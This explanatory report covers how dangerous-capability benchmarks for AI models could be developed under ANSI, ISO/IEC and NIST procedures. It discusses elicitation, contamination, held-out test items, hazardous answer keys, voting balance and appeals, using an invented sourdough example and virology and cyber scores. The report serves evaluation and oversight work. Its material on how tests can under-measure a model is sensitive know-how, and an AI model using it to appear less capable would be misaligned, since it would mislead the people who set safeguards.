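# Developing dangerous-capability benchmarks by open standards procedures and protecting their test items from leakage

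## Dangerous-capability benchmarks and what makes their results believable

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most of these evaluations concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that act with little supervision. Some are large trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help. A dangerous-capability benchmark is a cheaper kind of evaluation, in which testers give every model the same fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results by the same rule.

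Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by reading its code, so developers have to test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. It also notes that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. Companies publish such results in documents called model reports or system cards. The company that built the model often also chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the scores.

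Standards bodies publish a draft, take comments from anyone for a fixed period, answer objections in writing and number each version. A benchmark developed this way might be more believable than one a company wrote for itself. Unlike a standard for screw threads, however, a benchmark can leak into the training data of the model it tests.

### One item, from draft to release decision

A test item consists of a question, its answer key and its grading rule. Suppose that baking sourdough were a dangerous skill, and that a company wanted to know whether its new model could teach it to beginners. A professional baker writes this question: "A beginner's loaf came out dense and gummy after the dough had risen for four hours in a kitchen at 17 °C. Which of these changes would probably help: a longer rise, a warmer place for the rise, twice the salt, a longer bake, or a cooler oven?" The baker's answer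 key lists the first two. A second baker, who hasn't seen the key, also picks the longer bake, reasonably, because an underbaked loaf is gummy too. The first baker then adds to the question that the middle of the loaf had reached 98 °C, which means it was fully baked, and the two bakers now agree on the answer.

Grading is mechanical here. The model gets the point only if it picks exactly the right two changes. Five options allow 31 different selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. If the question had asked for the single best answer, a blind guess would succeed 20% of the time. Grading free-text answers requires a written scoring guide and an expert or a second AI model to apply it.

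The company collects 200 such items, which form a suite together with the instructions for running and scoring them. A tester gives the model every item several times and averages the results, which yields a score of 71%, with a sampling error of about six points either way. That score means little by itself, so the company had earlier given the same items to people. Home bakers averaged 35% and professionals 60%. The company had also written down before the test that it would rule the danger out if the model scored below 35% and investigate further if it scored above 60%.

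A score of 71% on questions about bread is still not enough to conclude that the model can turn beginners into bakers, because answering questions about bread is easier than baking it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample threshold that is similarly asymmetric. On a multiple-choice laboratory test, a score under 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it.

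The company's next step depends on its safety framework, its policy on which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. It can run a trial in which beginners bake with and without the model. It can also block questions about bread, sell only to vetted customers, or not release the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes testing in stages. Developers first compare the new model with one they already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for the particular skills that experts think hold novices back. If the model has those skills, they simulate a large part of the misuse scenario from end to end. Benchmarks are used mainly in the earlier stages.

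Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, for which Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.80. The company concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science background who wants to make a known weapon. It released the model anyway, in a general version with filters that block high-risk biology requests and a less restricted version for vetted users. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having this capability, so the scores mostly confirmed an existing decision.

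Two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections and released it. At both companies, crossing a threshold changed the safeguards but did not stop the release. A test that underestimates a model's capability could therefore leave the public with weaker safeguards than the model needs.

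### Three things called a standard

People in this field use "standard" to mean three different things, and they often answer an argument about one by talking about another.

A standard can be a document on how to test, such as *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It explains how outside evaluators should choose, run and debug an existing benchmark and keep records, but not how to build a new benchmark or interpret the results.

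A standard can also specify how to report results. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark, such as the number of items, the grading method and the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet every criterion even if the test it describes is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

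A benchmark can also be the standard itself, as a reference weight is. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent candidate, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

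Even when a tester follows the best guidance available and reports fully, the test items can be flawed; for example, the answer key can be wrong. Open procedures for the benchmark itself would have to cover the items and their grading rules, and the need for secrecy makes that difficult.

### Who writes, runs and checks the tests

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models, run many of the tests and decide on release. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found only a few government agencies and a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, outside these companies.

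The American agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the president ordered agencies that September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which explains the new name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

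Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget. Both countries belong to the International Network, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and includes nine countries and the European Union.

The remaining bodies work on standards and shared benchmarks. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that runs shared benchmarks for AI hardware and, more recently, AI safety. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits the American organisations that write standards, but does not write any itself. It holds those organisations to rules on openness and how they handle objections. ISO and IEC are the international standards organisations, where national bodies vote on the text of standards. They run a joint committee on AI.

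### Six questions about a score

Whether a reader should believe a reported score comes down to six questions.

1. Are the items correct? Experts write wrong answer keys, and automatic graders misjudge good answers. Anthropic ran a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It then conceded that the scoring may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus, and it intends to drop the test.

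2. Do the items measure the danger claimed? The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers often under-assess the validity of benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average in virology, yet reviewers who worked with it on weapons scenarios found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Outsiders may not even know what a test asks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and could not tell whether it called for recalling facts or for planning. With 33 questions, sampling error alone is about 17 points either way for a score near 50%.

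3. Did the tester push the model hard enough? Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a larger computing budget. Too little of it makes a dangerous model look safe. Refusals have the same effect, which is why Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. Elicitation can also go wrong in the other direction, when testers adjust their prompts until they fit the very items that produce the final score. To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the reported run. The price is precision: with only 50 of the 200 sourdough items left for the final run, the margin of error doubles to about 13 points.

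4. Was the tester independent? A lab-internal suite is one that the company whose model takes the test also writes, runs and reports. Mixed cases are common. Outsiders wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. McCaslin and colleagues recall Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its own diesel cars. An outside tester is only a partial remedy, since the company still controls the door: Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

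5. Had the model seen the items? Leakage, or contamination, means that information about the answers reached the model by some route other than the ability under test, most simply because the items were in its training data. The usual defence is a held-out set, made up of items that the testers never publish and keep from model developers. (The items that a tester saves for a final run are a different thing, since the developer may know them well.) A held-out set is no complete cure. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and finds that a private set addresses one.

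6. Can others repeat the result? Small changes in method can alter the conclusion. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio later ran both in its recommended format, where the model must find every right answer, and o3 led by 44% to 35%. Anthropic's switch to an updated version of the same test even reversed the order of two of its models: Claude Opus 5 had led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, and afterwards trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which is reasonable, but a reader who compared an old report with a new one could easily draw the wrong lesson.

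### Scrutiny against secrecy

An outsider has to read the items to check the sourdough answer key, judge whether the suite is about baking at all, or rerun it. But once the items are on the open web, a developer's crawler may collect them and the next model may train on them, even if nobody intended it. A high score could then reflect memorization. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop this reason for withholding DualChem's data, saying that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that a government needs questions the models have not encountered.

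Some items are also hazardous in themselves. For example, the answer key to a good question about making a pathogen more dangerous is a set of instructions. Testers can publish an ordinary item once they have retired it, because leakage no longer matters, but the reason to keep a hazardous item secret remains after it is retired.

Anyone can check the items in a fully public suite and repeat its results, but the suite becomes less trustworthy with each new generation of models. Keeping a suite fully secret may stop its items from leaking, but readers then have to take the tester's word for what it contains. Company practice in 2025 was closer to full secrecy. Reed and colleagues compared three of that spring's more detailed model reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the STREAM checklist. They found no example question from any chemical or biological benchmark in the three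 reports. They argue that including a single example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have little downside and tell readers a good deal.

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers must then trust the institute, which can change over time. ABC News reported in November that officials at CAISI, the US centre for AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. Some critics fear that politics could alter or mute those findings, while others expect the closer tie to bring the centre prominence and money.

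A tester who keeps the test items secret can usually still disclose how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, who ran the test and when the company fixed its threshold. Some elicitation methods are trade secrets or could help an attacker, but most of this information is harmless. Even so, none of the three reports described its elicitation in full. A group drafting a benchmark could publish its rules on all of these points for open comment, along with the threat the suite addresses and a few sample items, and show only the live items to a smaller group of reviewers.

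## How to run open comment and answer objections

A group that wanted to write a benchmark in the open could borrow most of its rules from ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, which sets the minimum procedures for American standards organisations. ANSI issued the current edition in January 2025 (ANSI, 2025) and confirmed in February 2026 that it still applied without change (ANSI, 2026). There are some 14,000 American National Standards, according to ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025), so organisations have had plenty of practice with these procedures, though probably few of those standards contained dangerous information.

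Each organisation adds its own procedures to the minimum requirements. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), a short example, specifies several numbers that ANSI leaves open. NIST's information technology laboratory uses these procedures, and their voter categories are designed around fingerprint and other biometric systems.

Suppose an accredited organisation wants to develop 200 questions that test whether a model can help a novice troubleshoot virology laboratory work.

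### Announcing the project

The organisation first sends ANSI a notice to publish in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. The notice explains why the project is needed, names the groups that the standard will probably affect and lists the categories of people who will vote on it. Readers have 30 days to comment. If a reader comments that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing or already announced American standard, the organisation has to meet the affected groups within 90 days of the comment deadline, though the outcome isn't binding. It can't release a draft for public review before that meeting, unless it tried in good faith to arrange one and failed.

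Objections about the threat are much easier to address at this stage than after experts have written 200 questions. For example, a biosecurity researcher may think that novices fail at obtaining materials rather than at troubleshooting, in which case the suite would measure the wrong thing however good its questions were. But few virologists read standards bulletins. ANSI also requires notice to all known parties with a direct and material interest, which for a benchmark probably means writing to them individually. If every comment at this stage comes from an AI company or a standards professional, the notice hasn't reached the people who know the subject.

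### Who gets a vote

The consensus body is the group that votes on the standard. Under ANSI's rules, anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The organisation developing the standard can't impose undue financial barriers, reserve votes for its own members, or unreasonably restrict votes to people with particular technical qualifications.

Almost anyone could claim a direct interest in preventing the spread of an engineered virus. In practice, the organisation has to sort applicants into categories, and ANSI asks it to consider at least producers, users and general interest. For the virology suite, producers would be the AI companies whose models are tested. Users would be organisations that rely on the scores, such as government agencies, insurers and businesses that buy access to models. General interest would include academic virologists and public health groups. Private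 evaluators probably need a separate category, since a company that sells tests gains when a standard requires more testing. ANSI lists testing laboratories among the possible extra categories, but it forbids creating categories to get around the balance rule.

Under that rule, no category should hold more than a third of the seats if the standard is safety-related, so a body of 24 could have at most 8 members from AI companies. For other standards, no category should hold a majority, which would allow up to 12. A third is the right limit for a dangerous-capability benchmark because the benchmark exists to inform decisions about severe harm. An organisation could argue for the limit of half on the grounds that a benchmark is only a measuring instrument, and NIST does use that limit for its biometric standards, but those points don't outweigh the benchmark's role in safety decisions.

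ANSI describes the limit as the historical criterion, and an organisation that doesn't meet it can keep working but has to look for more members from other categories. NIST specifies at least two attempts to find them. ANSI also doesn't require a test of whether one interest dominated the process unless somebody complains in writing.

The seat count does not always reveal domination. A professor may be classified as general interest while an AI company pays for their time, so ANSI has organisations classify members by employer or sponsor and requires members to disclose relevant funding. The organisation only has to reveal affiliations on request, but for a benchmark it should publish them from the start. Another warning sign is when one company's staff make up most of a drafting group and the full body approves the group's text with few changes.

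### Hazardous questions and an open membership

Open membership gives up to 8 seats to the companies whose models will take the test. If the consensus body read the live questions, the questions would no longer be held out, even if nobody leaked them. An applicant with bad intentions could also join to read them.

Two of ANSI's rules suggest keeping the live questions outside the standard. A published standard may include material that didn't go through the consensus process, but the organisation must mark that material clearly, and it can't contain anything a user must do to conform. A standard also can't require a particular testing laboratory or a proprietary product, meaning one that nobody can obtain or recreate without the owner's consent. So, on a plain reading, an American National Standard could not require testers to use a secret set of questions that one laboratory holds. At most,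 a note could name DualChem, the chemistry benchmark whose data Scale AI withholds, as one known source, with the words "or the equivalent", and only if testers could reasonably obtain it.

The body can vote on a specification that sets out the threat and the rules for writing, grading and running the questions, with a few harmless samples. Any competent group could then build a secret set of questions to that specification and have vetted reviewers check it. But two such sets may differ in difficulty, so scores on them would not be directly comparable.

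### How long to take comments, and whether to publish them

The minimum period for public comment depends on how readers get the draft. Under NIST's procedures, it is 30 days if the full text of the changes fits in *Standards Action*, 45 days if readers can get an electronic copy within a day of asking, and 60 days otherwise. An interested party in any member country of the World Trade Organization can also ask for 60 days in total, with some exceptions for safety, health and the environment.

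A benchmark draft would normally qualify for a 45-day comment period, but 60 days seems better for the first full version. Outside experts do this work in their spare time, and some will want to try the sample questions on a few models before commenting. A foreign government institute could probably insist on 60 days anyway. Later drafts that change only a clause or two could have 30 days.

ANSI allows the organisation to hold the vote during the comment period. That could save a month, but members would vote before seeing what outsiders found. They can change their votes later, but under NIST's procedures the original vote stands if a member doesn't reply, so a busy member's uninformed vote could easily become final.

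ANSI requires organisations to answer objectors and report unresolved objections to the voters, but not to publish the comments. A benchmark developer should publish them by default so that outsiders can see which criticisms it received and how it dealt with them. The exception is hazardous comments. A virologist, for example, might reveal a better method by explaining in detail why the official answer to a sample question would fail in the laboratory. The developer could ask commenters to put such details in a confidential annex, publish the rest, and state in a public log how many passages it withheld and who decided to withhold them. If most of the withheld passages come from the benchmark's critics, someone independent should review them.

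An employee of an AI company who thinks the elicitation rules are too weak may be willing to say so only anonymously. The comment log could give that person's category of interest without the name.

### Writing an answer

ANSI requires the organisation to try to resolve every objection raised in comments on the draft, and to send each objector a written disposition, which states what it decided and why. An objection counts as resolved only when the objector accepts the proposed solution or agrees to change a negative vote.

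Here is what a record might look like for the virology suite. The suite, the objector and the decision are invented, but the evidence is real.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objection 17 | Clause 6.2 asks for the one right answer out of five. A model can find it by ruling out bad options, without knowing how to fix the experiment. All 200 questions should ask for every right answer. |
| Objector | A university virologist (general interest), during public comment |
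| Evidence | OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied on the Virology Capabilities Test in the one-answer format, but o3 led clearly when models had to find every right answer. |
| Decision | Accept for 160 questions, reject for 40 |
| Reason | The one-answer format can hide a difference between models and makes blind guesses more likely to succeed. But 40 of the questions have only one right answer, so the old format suits them. |
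| Change made | Clause 6.2 now requires the new format for 160 questions and a separate score for the other 40. |
| Version affected | Draft 0.3. The change first appears in draft 0.4, and pilot scores from the two drafts are not comparable. |
| Objector's reply | Not satisfied. The new format also works for questions with one right answer, as long as the model doesn't know how many there are. |
| Status | Unresolved. The organisation has sent the objection to all 24 voters and told the objector about the right to appeal. |

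The objector is right about the 40 questions, and voters may well notice this when they read the reply, which is a good reason to include replies in the record. A reply of "noted" or "out of scope" would have given voters no reasoning to judge.

The new clause is what ANSI calls a substantive change, which includes adding, deleting or revising any requirement. Even changing a "should" to a "shall" counts, as when "testers should give a model ten attempts" becomes "testers shall give a model ten attempts". The organisation has to list such changes for public comment again, which may bring new objections.

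Unanswered comments are fairly easy to detect if the organisation numbers every objection on arrival and publishes the numbers. It is harder to tell when it has filed an awkward objection under the wrong heading. ANSI lets organisations treat comments unrelated to the draft as new proposals and hold late comments over to the next review. Treating a comment as a new proposal makes sense for a request for a cyber suite instead. If the organisation did the same with a virologist's objection that the suite tests the wrong skill, it would be avoiding the main issue. A public log at least lets others see that this happened.

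### Counting the votes

ANSI lets each organisation set its exact voting rule. In ANSI's example, a majority of the consensus body must vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must approve.

Suppose 18 of the 24 members vote on the virology suite: 11 approve, 4 disapprove and 3 abstain. More than half the members have voted, so enough have taken part. Without the abstentions there are 15 votes, and two-thirds of 15 is 10. The draft passes with 11 votes, or 73%.

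If all four opponents gave reasons, the organisation must still try to resolve each objection and answer it in writing. If none of the four is satisfied, it sends all 24 members the objections, its attempts to resolve them and any substantive changes, and the members may change their votes. This step is called recirculation, and NIST allows 30 days for it. The draft would still pass if one supporter switched to opposing it, because 10 of 15 votes is exactly two-thirds, but it would fail if two did.

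NIST's voting rule is stricter than ANSI's example. The draft needs approval from two-thirds of those voting and from a majority of the whole list, again leaving out abstentions. That reduces the list from 24 to 21, so a majority is 11, and the draft passes with exactly 11 approvals. The six members who never voted still count toward the 21, so they have nearly the same effect as opponents.

Low turnout also weakens the balance rule. If all 24 members approve or disapprove, a draft needs 16 votes, so a category with 8 seats can't block it alone. If only 15 do, 6 members of that category are enough to block it. AI companies can pay staff to keep up with ballots, while an academic volunteer may not find the time. NIST removes members who miss two ballots in a row, which should raise turnout but may also leave fewer volunteers. An organisation that cares about balance should check it among the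 votes cast as well as the seats.

ANSI's Board of Standards Review then examines any standard that still has unresolved objections. It checks whether the organisation followed its procedures, reached consensus and tried to resolve the objections, and it can refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest. ANSI exempts some organisations with an exceptional record from this review but subjects them to extra audits. Even for an exempt organisation, the review is worth having if the benchmark needs to convince sceptics.

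### Appeals, and who can afford them

An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the organisation and then to ANSI. According to ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process*, the Board of Standards Review hears only procedural complaints, so it considers whether a technical issue received due process but not whether the body decided it correctly. The virologist could win by showing that nobody answered the objection or that the voters never received it, but not by proving that 40 questions use an inferior format.

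A standards body can follow every procedure and still approve a bad grading rule or a misleading threat description, so following procedure doesn't guarantee an accurate benchmark. ANSI permits organisations to hear appeals on non-procedural grounds too, and a benchmark developer should probably do so, with a panel of subject experts who had no part in the original decision.

At NIST, an appellant has 30 days to complain about a decision, and NIST has 30 days to respond. If they can't settle the matter, a panel of three people with no stake in the dispute holds a hearing and decides in writing within 30 days. Each side must accept at least two of the three members. At ANSI, an appeal is due within 15 working days after notice of the decision, the filing fee is $1,200, and each side gets 30 minutes at the hearing. ANSI can waive or reduce the fee for hardship. The appellant can then go to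 an Appeals Board, which grants a hearing only if the appellant makes a plausible case that the earlier decision was clearly wrong.

Unpaid time is probably a bigger obstacle than the fee. A volunteer goes unpaid through meetings, drafts and several ballots, and then through an appeal that can take months. ANSI bans undue financial barriers but doesn't require anyone to pay participants for their time. A benchmark developer could pay its independent members with government or charitable money. If AI companies supplied the money, the disclosure rule might well move those members into the producers' category, as it should. The organisation should also track who drops out. If public health groups comment on the first draft but not the third, it should ask them whether they were satisfied or ran out of money.

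The American standards body ANSI has a faster route, the provisional standard, for limited circumstances. It allows a two-week ballot, approval by two-thirds of those voting, and recirculation of comments for as little as one week. The organisation must start the full process within 45 days and withdraw the provisional version within two years. It doesn't have to try to resolve comments on a provisional standard or offer an appeal. A benchmark team that used this route to keep up with new models could therefore call its benchmark a standard, but readers would lack most of the usual reasons to trust it.

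### The international route

The 2026 edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first with a single common set of procedures for both organisations. In their joint committees, each country has one vote, and its national body is supposed to take account of all interests in the country before voting. Only national bodies and recognised outside organisations have the right to comment, so an individual virologist has to go through one of them.

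A standard normally goes through these stages, with the periods that apply by default:

| Stage | What happens | Time for replies | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds approve, and at least four or five countries (depending on the committee's size) commit experts |
| Working draft | Experts write a text | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
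| Committee draft | Countries comment | 8 weeks | Consensus, in the chair's judgment |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries approve, and at most a quarter of all votes are negative |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |

The periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing and revision. In the American process, 30 days' notice, 60 days of comment and 30 days each for the ballot and recirculation come to about 21 weeks. The ISO/IEC periods can fall to 20 weeks if the chair cuts the proposal vote to eight weeks and skips the committee draft, and the enquiry draft passes without technical changes and goes straight to publication. For urgent needs, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification after an eight-week vote with a simple majority, but the specification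 lasts no more than six years. ISO/IEC cancel any standards project that takes more than 36 months to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to a year.

At the committee stage, the committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus rather than counting votes. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile them. It doesn't have to be unanimous. The leaders decide whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important part of those interests. If both are true, they have to try in good faith to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto. This gives the chair considerable power, so anyone judging a benchmark from such a committee would want to know who the chair works for.

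The later votes protect minorities better than ANSI's example does. If the 18 voters in that example were participating countries, the draft would fail, because 4 negative votes out of 15 are 26.7%, just over the one-quarter limit. ISO/IEC disregard a negative vote that comes without technical comments. If one of the four countries had sent no technical comments, the count would be 3 out of 14, or 21%, and the draft would pass.

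Committees have to respond to all comments on committee and enquiry drafts. Within 12 weeks of the enquiry vote, the national bodies receive a report with the comments and the secretariat's observations on each one. The final vote allows no technical changes, and the secretariat marks any comments as "noted for future consideration". A flaw in the grading rule that is first spotted at that point will probably stay in the published standard until a correction or revision. National bodies can appeal a decision within eight weeks, but an appeal about a draft has to involve a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC.

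Outsiders see less of this process than they would under a public log, because ISO/IEC exclude the media from meetings and participants may not comment publicly on the positions others took there. This discretion may help when a discussion comes close to hazardous detail, but it makes it hard for sceptical readers to tell whether the committee took an objection seriously.

ISO/IEC also have a procedure for standards published as databases, which suits a collection of test items better than the procedure for documents. A national body, among others, can request a change to a single entry without reopening the whole standard. Preparing the request normally takes up to four weeks, comments eight, revision up to four and the vote six, or about 22 weeks. Purely editorial changes can skip most of this, but correcting a wrong answer key would probably not count as editorial, since it could change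 a model's score.

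## What procedures AI evaluation guidance follows today

Several organisations have recently published guidance on testing AI models, and the US government has helped create two new tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST asks the public to comment on its guidance, which contains no test items. Nobody has reported a public comment period for either of the two new tests, which do contain test items.

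### NIST's draft on running benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary, is the nearest thing the United States has to a general manual for AI benchmarks. NIST's testing centre, then named CAISI, released the draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main audience is technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It has no part on writing new items.

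The comment period on the draft lasted 60 days, until 31 March. CAISI asked which practices were missing, which content was wrong, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful than a benchmark. Anyone could email comments in any form, from a marked-up copy to a list of bullet points, which made it easy for a virologist who would never join a standards committee to take part.

CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the feedback, although the emails might be subject to public disclosure. It also didn't promise to answer individual objections. So unless commenters publish their own letters, outsiders can't see how many people objected to a passage or whether NIST had a good reason for not changing it.

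The January draft seems to have no final version yet. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in its own guidance. Eight months after the comment deadline, there is apparently no public response to the comments.

### What Princeton researchers asked for

One group, at Princeton University, published its letter as *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The researchers mainly object that benchmark testing concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects how reliable it is. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

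They run each task five times themselves and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want testers to reword the instructions, change data formats, simulate technical faults, ask the model how confident it is, and report the worst outcomes along with the average.

Repeated runs also matter for dangerous capabilities, partly because they show how much an attacker could gain by retrying. Suppose two models both score 70% on a set of hacking tasks. Model A always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. An attacker who tries every task five times would still solve only 70% of them with model A, but would solve 99.8% of them at least once with model B.

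The Princeton researchers are mostly thinking of businesses that need a dependable agent. Such a business would probably prefer model A because it can identify and work around that model's failures. The attacker would prefer model B, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and the attacker can usually see which. A novice in a virology laboratory often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so model B's inconsistency would give some protection there. An average of 70% hides these differences between the models. Results for each task would show them, and the draft already suggests that testers consider reporting those results.

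The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark can make a model look unreliable. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were wrong, so an agent that solved a task and was confident about it looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents got better scores for predicting their own success. The researchers ask NIST to warn testers about this. The warning would help most with public benchmarks, whose answer keys testers can check.

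The researchers' request about transcripts is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. The draft describes releasing full records of what the model did as an emerging practice, and the researchers want NIST to call it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. On τ-bench, the transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which couldn't be seen from the final scores. But transcripts from a virology suite would contain the questions and, wherever the model succeeded, the answers. NIST could reasonably accept the request for ordinary benchmarks and recommend that only vetted reviewers see transcripts from hazardous ones. A written disposition would show whether NIST had considered this risk.

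### NIST's other drafts

NIST is also seeking comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with what they could do otherwise, for example with an internet search. It released the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on 24 November 2026 and will accept comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for superintelligence.) Uplift studies address the question that decision-makers care about more directly than benchmarks do, so this draft may prove more important than AI 800-2 for biological and chemical risks.

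NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more general. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of any AI system, from a statistical model to an agent. NIST accepted comments for 60 days, until 6 October. It said that it "may release comments" and that all of them were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act. This policy is somewhat more open than the one for AI 800-2, but comments still become public only if NIST chooses to release them or someone files a request.

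NIST also said that its staff may use software, including AI, to summarise or analyse the comments on AI 200-2. This is sensible if there are hundreds of comments, but a summary might include a request for clearer definitions made by ten people and leave out a serious mistake that only one person found.

The fourth project would lead to a formal standard. In March 2025 NIST began to write "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards that it hands over to the private organisations that develop standards. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is the outline for one of them. It would go through these steps:

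1. NIST publishes the outline and takes comments. Those that arrived by 12 September 2025 would count toward the first full draft. All submissions become part of the public record.
2. NIST writes the full draft and invites comments again.
3. NIST submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on AI standards.
4. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and the ISO/IEC committee on AI accepts it, the normal international rules apply.

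NIST gives up control of the document at the third step. It doesn't expect to maintain it after that, and will have no more influence than a typical contributor. The committee could therefore remove a rule that someone had persuaded NIST to include, and that person would have to object through a national body.

The zero draft also won't contain a benchmark. NIST plans a framework of terms, concepts and processes, and writes that the field is developing too rapidly for a specific technical standard. That pace is the best argument against trying to standardise a dangerous-capability benchmark now, because models might master every item during the 38 or more weeks that international procedure takes. But the objection applies mainly to the items, which a group could update under a more stable specification.

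NIST also runs its own tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides.

### Guidance from invited experts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation. The network's members developed the guidance from their own work, and there's no sign that they asked for public comment. It doesn't cover uplift studies, tests of safeguards or the special problems of testing agents, so it leaves out much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities.

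Some of the network's advice is hard to follow for a secret benchmark. The network tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, but it also notes that keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. An outside evaluator can inspect private items only with the permission of whoever holds them. The network also warns that automating the grading can push testers toward skills that a machine can easily score, and it recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample. In a dangerous-capability suite, experts who didn't write the answer key should grade that sample.

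McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies on STREAM, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Consulting selected experts is quicker than open comment, and experts may speak more frankly in private. But the writers decide whom to ask, so an outsider with a good objection may never hear about the draft. McCaslin and colleagues labelled the standard version 1 and invited others to improve it, so critics at least have a fixed text to work from.

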